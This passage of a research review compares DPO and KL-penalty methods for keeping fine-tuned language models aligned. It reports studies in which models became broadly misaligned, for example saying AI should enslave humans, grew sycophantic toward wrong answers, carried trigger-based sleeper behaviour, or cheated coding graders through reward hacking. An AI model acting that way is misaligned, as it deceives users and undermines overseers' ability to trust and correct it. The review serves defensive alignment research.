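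The same distinction weakens Kolář's argument by induction. Each round of training would have to preserve ethical behaviour on all prompts, including those for which the model has not yet produced a bad answer, and prevent small declines from adding up. Kolář compares the model with a frozen copy from the start of training, so the loss on a pair reflects the full change in its ratio. Truong and colleagues replace the reference after each task, which resets every margin to zero. With β at 0.1, a drift of 2 nats per task raises the loss on a pair only to 0.798. Five such drifts would reduce a good answer's probability from 90% to 0.04% on a prompt with two possible answers.

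One way to protect more of the distribution is to add a likelihood term on the chosen responses. This term can itself pull the model away from the reference, but Cho and colleagues point out that it amounts to a KL divergence from the distribution of chosen responses to the trained model. If the developer samples the chosen responses from the reference model without selecting among them, their distribution is the same as the reference model's, and the likelihood term estimates KL(reference ‖ model). Keeping only the good answers would anchor the model only to the reference's good behaviour.

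A developer can also add an explicit KL penalty to the preference loss. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) combines such a penalty with a limit on the size of each update. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1 cut the KL divergence from about 1.0 to 0.3, while accuracy stayed at about 0.54. This is weak evidence that the penalty does no harm, because a model with accuracy that low has learned little about the preferences that the penalty could damage.

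## Experiments that use DPO to preserve a model's behaviour

Two experiments add a DPO term to the loss of a different task to keep a language model well behaved. Both test this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

### Emergent misalignment as a test

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to coding. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

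The same insecure code didn't produce similar misalignment when the users in the training data explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalises from the intent that its answers seem to reveal.

Emergent misalignment is a good test because a successful method has to let the model learn the narrow task while keeping its behaviour the same everywhere else. A method that blocked all learning would preserve that other behaviour perfectly but be useless.

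### DPO and KL on harmful medical advice

In *Selective Generalization* (July 2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting such side effects. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and wanted it to give bad advice on medical questions but behave well on everything else. Their alignment data was about 300 examples from a dataset of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

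The simplest method mixed these examples into the training data, with or without extra weight. Another added a KL penalty on the alignment data, and a third penalised changes in the model's internal representations of that data. Gradient projection removed the part of each task update that would affect the loss on the alignment data. The DPO method trained on alignment pairs alongside the task. Safe LoRA and O-LoRA restricted the directions in which the weights could move.

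KL and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere, although no method avoided the trade-off. Mixing in the alignment examples without extra weight made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved general behaviour, but the model learned less from the task. Results varied little between runs.

This is the most direct evidence that an added DPO term can work, but it does not show that DPO is better than a KL penalty. Azarbal and colleagues single out the KL penalty in their summary.

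The alignment data may have favoured DPO over ordinary training. One of the researchers said in the discussion under the post that some of the preferred answers were "not that aligned on their own", only better than the rejected ones. Suppose a user is furious with a neighbour, and the chosen answer suggests a spiteful letter while the rejected one suggests violence. Ordinary training on the chosen answer would teach the model to be spiteful. The DPO gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, so whatever the answers have in common largely cancels, leaving a push away from violence.

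Dominance by rejected responses does little harm on such a pair, because the developer has no reason to make the spiteful letter more likely. A KL penalty avoids the problem because it uses the dataset's text only to compare the two models, and its target is the reference model's probabilities.

The comparison therefore shows that DPO coped better with flawed examples than imitation did. The researchers agreed that the experiment was worth repeating with answers sampled from the reference model. Ordinary training on such answers acts like a KL penalty, so the gap between the two methods should shrink.

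Because DPO trains a model only on the differences between chosen and rejected responses, the model can also learn differences that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO pairs with neutral-looking content can make a model more sycophantic because of the models that wrote the responses. It recommends taking chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. A developer who pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's answers may therefore also change behaviours that the pairs don't target.

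### A sycophancy test on a smaller model

Azarbal and colleagues also ran a test closer to the example of a model that should correct its users. They trained Gemma 2B on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at maths but also more likely to confirm wrong answers, including on questions about capital cities and medicine. To count only real sycophancy, they looked at questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly.

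The alignment data consisted of corrections of false claims about capital cities. Azarbal and colleagues found the KL penalty and the constraint on internal representations promising, but did not single out DPO. Gradient projection gave the best combination of maths and honesty.

This is surprising because a correction and a confirmation contrast about as clearly as the two responses in a DPO pair can. But the confidence intervals were wide even with six training runs per method, so the result is weak evidence against DPO. The model's sycophancy varied a lot between runs even when it trained on the maths data alone.

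The subject of the alignment data also mattered. Alignment examples prevented sycophancy on greatest-common-divisor questions only when they too were about greatest common divisors.

A toy experiment showed a similar pattern. Gemma first learned to assign colours to points according to a rule that depended on a trigger word. Azarbal and colleagues then trained it to swap the colours for words about positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding examples with a single word from another category usually protected that word and little else. Adding examples with five words from one category also protected other categories, though words about negative emotions were protected least. These runs used ordinary training, so they don't show how far the protection provided by DPO pairs would spread.

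### Kolář's added DPO term

Kolář (June 2026) used the insecure-code task with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and gave the DPO loss a weight of 0.1. Every ten training steps, the model answered 24 harmless questions 100 times each, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, scored the answers for alignment.

Over five runs, the final score was 91 ± 0.7 with the DPO term and 85 ± 2.1 without it. The model learned to write the bad code about equally well either way, and the DPO term lengthened training by only about 3%. The best alternative, representation engineering, steers a model through its internal activations. It scored 90 ± 0.8, so DPO's advantage over it is within the noise.

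The difference of six points is hard to interpret. Kolář read the answers and found that some scoring 85 or 90 contained nothing misaligned by human standards, and that the judge had merely disagreed with them. An average of 85 could therefore mean that the judge marked every answer down slightly over such disagreements, or that about one answer in fifteen scored zero while the rest averaged 91, which would be far more serious.

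A single score also doesn't show which behaviours changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse. The researchers also compared most trained models with a control trained on the same prompts but with good answers, and they measured general ability so that they wouldn't mistake a loss of competence for misalignment. Kolář's experiment has no such control and doesn't measure general ability, though it does exclude incoherent answers.

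Kolář gives no scores for the failed attempts without negative examples. The proposed explanation is that misaligned models occupy a small region of the possible weights, which training can easily avoid once it has negative examples. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis, but the failure does fit the medical-advice result, where mixing in good answers was also not enough.

In another experiment, Kolář applied the method to models that were already misaligned to various degrees, and all of them returned to aligned behaviour. Whether this is evidence that DPO can reverse preferences depends on which model was the reference. If it was the original, aligned model, it probably ranked most of the pairs correctly, and the DPO term only had to restore those rankings. If it was the misaligned model, DPO may have reversed its incorrect rankings.

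Fast recovery can also be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length explained most of the effect. When the lengths matched, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

Because the pairs come from the model's own bad answers, the method can't correct behaviour that the model doesn't show. Kolář tried it on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger is present. The method had nothing to correct until the trigger appeared, and then it worked.

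### Lin and Han's experiment on forgetting

*Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) provides the best evidence that DPO training can leave a model's other abilities intact. Lin and Han used DPO as the main loss. They collected maths problems that Qwen3-8B had got wrong and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct the solutions with as few changes as possible. This produced about 4,000 pairs, with the corrected solution as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

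To separate the effect of the implicit reward from that of the rejected responses, they included a loss that uses only the chosen response:

Reward-SFT loss = −log σ(r⁺)

Here r⁺ is the implicit reward of the chosen response. The paper's own method has several versions, and the simplest adds a matching term for the rejected response, −log σ(−r⁻). The table gives the average score on six maths benchmarks and the score on IFEval, the test of instruction following.

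| Training | Maths | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary training on the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 83.7 |
| Separate terms for chosen and rejected | 51.5 | 85.8 |

Ordinary training made the model better at maths but worse at following instructions. DPO and Reward-SFT preserved instruction following but did not improve maths. The models had still learned something, because their scores on Connect Four puzzles rose from 10.9 to 31.8 with DPO and to 35.2 with Reward-SFT.

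Since Reward-SFT never sees a rejected response, Lin and Han conclude that the implicit reward is what prevents forgetting. They explain this with the gradients. Ordinary training pushes the chosen response's log-probability up with a constant strength of 1. For Reward-SFT, the strength is

β · σ(−r⁺)

The paper calls the factor σ(−r⁺) an "Elastic Tether". Like σ(−m) in DPO, it starts at 0.5 and then shrinks, but it depends only on the chosen response. Training on a solution therefore slows down once the model has learned it, whereas ordinary training keeps raising the solution's probability.

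Lin and Han also describe it as automatic early stopping for each example. That is more accurate than "tether", because a fading gradient doesn't pull the model back.

The learning rate may account for part of the result. Ordinary training used a rate five times as high as the paper's own method did. The baselines' settings were tuned, but if DPO and Reward-SFT used the lower rate, those models may have forgotten less simply because their weights moved less. The three-point drop on IFEval is also only about 16 of its 541 prompts, and the reported variation comes from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the training.

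### Why the tether doesn't carry over to an added term

When DPO is the main loss, the fading factor slows down all of the training. When DPO is an added term, the factor applies only to that term:

total gradient = task gradient − λ · β · σ(−m) · (g⁺ − g⁻)

As before, g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. This formula doesn't weaken the task gradient as the model moves away from the reference. In Lin and Han's experiment, learning from the maths data caused the forgetting, and the tether worked by limiting that learning. With an added DPO term, learning the task could change the model's behaviour, and the tether doesn't limit that learning.

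A comparison in Lin and Han's appendix supports the same conclusion. When they combined DPO with ordinary training on the same data, the IFEval score fell from 83.0 to 81.5, while their own method scored 84.1. The added ordinary training apparently brought back some of the forgetting, although the difference is small.

Lin and Han's experiment also shows what happens when rejected responses dominate. Late in DPO training, the implicit reward of the chosen responses had stopped rising steadily, while that of the rejected responses fell sharply. Instruction following didn't suffer, so DPO could preserve an existing ability despite this flaw. But it taught the model almost no maths, while the loss with separate terms improved maths by 4.7 points on the same pairs. Lin and Han blame DPO's purely relative objective. If they are right, dominance by rejected responses made it harder for the model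 to learn a new skill.

Negative examples were essential in Kolář's experiment, whereas Reward-SFT worked without them, but the two experiments posed different problems. Nothing in Lin and Han's maths data favoured ignoring instructions, so gentler training was enough to prevent that side effect. Kolář's task consisted of bad behaviour, which the alignment term had to oppose. Kolář's failed attempts also used ordinary training, not Reward-SFT.

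One test of instruction following can't show that DPO preserves abilities in general. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that a model trained with DPO and a likelihood term got worse at some tasks but not others. Its preference data combined 200 pairs about using software tools correctly with 447 pairs about style, so the model was learning two different things at once.

### KL penalties as an alternative

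*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026, first released in August 2025) tested a KL penalty and several other defences, but not DPO. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on four datasets of subtly harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model scored as misaligned, on general questions and on questions from the training domain. A good defence lowers the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

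| Training data | General, no defence | General, KL | General, selected data | In domain, no defence | In domain, KL | In domain, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset, but it also reduced what the model learned from the task by 31% to 62%. Learning fell because Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the task data, so it opposed the changes that the task was meant to produce. Azarbal and colleagues applied their KL penalty to separate alignment data, where it interferes with the task less directly.

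The KL penalty lowered accuracy most on an arithmetic task in which the symbols for the basic operations had swapped meanings. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols, while training with the penalty reached 0% or 1%. However, on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, the penalty raised accuracy from 41.6% to 44.6%. A KL penalty on the task data may therefore do harm mainly when the task contradicts something the model has already learned.

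The "selected data" columns show the method that did best overall, which mixes in ordinary training examples equal to 5% of the task data. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. Even randomly chosen examples reduced general misalignment on the medical data from 19.8% to 4.4%. Azarbal and colleagues got no benefit from mixing in their alignment examples, so the choice of data may matter as much as the choice of loss. All the scores in the table come from single runs.

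They also suggest that Kolář's test was easy. Without any defence, the code data produced misaligned answers to only 4% of general questions, compared with 20% to 26% for the other datasets. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code may have had little misalignment to prevent.

The percentages can't be compared directly with those of Azarbal and colleagues, who counted any answer scoring below 80 as misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30, so only Azarbal and colleagues would count an answer scoring 60 as misaligned.

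Making a KL penalty stronger usually costs more of the task. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured this for a Qwen model learning from another model's malicious responses:

| Weight of the KL penalty | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

A more targeted penalty reduced misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. It applies only when the model's drift towards the unwanted trait goes outside a permitted range.

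### Applying the KL penalty under a different prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, published in October, avoided much of this cost by changing where the penalty applies. Their model learns the task under one system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The KL penalty compares the model with its starting point under the default prompt instead:

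total loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL(π₀ ‖ π) under the default prompt

One experiment trained models to cheat by exploiting flaws in coding tests (reward hacking) under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B cheated 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% of the time under others. With the penalty, it cheated 74.2% of the time under the training prompt but only 10.7% under others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty reduced the rate under other prompts from 87.1% to 24.5%.

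They got nearly the same results by sampling answers from the starting model under the default prompt and mixing them into the training data. This gave rates under other prompts of 9.2% for Qwen and 25.0% for Llama. The result supports the idea that Azarbal and colleagues' mixing method failed partly because its answers came from elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems by reinforcement learning, with a grader it could fool. They used the other direction of the divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), which suits this problem because the model did not cheat at the start.

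| Training | Reward hacking | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| With the KL penalty under the default prompt | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

The ranges cover four system prompts, including one that forbids cheating. Both penalties stopped the cheating, but only the one under the default prompt kept most of the gain in accuracy. The gain was small, and accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the evidence on cheating is much stronger than that on accuracy.

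Like this method, an added DPO term has the advantage that its alignment pairs can use prompts unlike those in the task. But it constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. None of these studies directly compared DPO and a KL penalty under a separate prompt.

### What the DPO experiments didn't measure

Both Kolář and Azarbal et al. measured how well the model learned the task and how it behaved on general questions. Neither study reports how the reference model ranked the alignment pairs, or how many pairs changed order during training, so we don't know whether their success depended on a reference model that already ranked the pairs correctly. If many pairs started and ended in the wrong order while the model still behaved well, that would be strong evidence that unreversed preferences don't matter when the DPO loss is used as a regulariser.

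They don't report the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses either, so good behaviour on general questions could mean that the chosen responses stayed likely or that they became less likely without causing harm. Lin and Han did track the implicit rewards of both responses, but they trained without a separate task loss.

None of the three studies reports the KL divergence from the reference model on unrelated prompts, a measurement that would test whether DPO keeps the model near its starting point. Scoring alignment on 24 questions might not reveal that a model had become blander, more repetitive or worse at some other subject. IFEval tests only one other ability, instruction following.

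The studies also didn't compare ordinary DPO with a repaired version, such as DPO-Positive or Bounded-DPO, as the added term, which would show whether removing the flaws improves preservation. Most of the missing measurements would take little extra compute, since DPO training already computes the log-probabilities of both responses under both models. Only the KL divergence would require sampling extra answers, on prompts unrelated to the task or the pairs.
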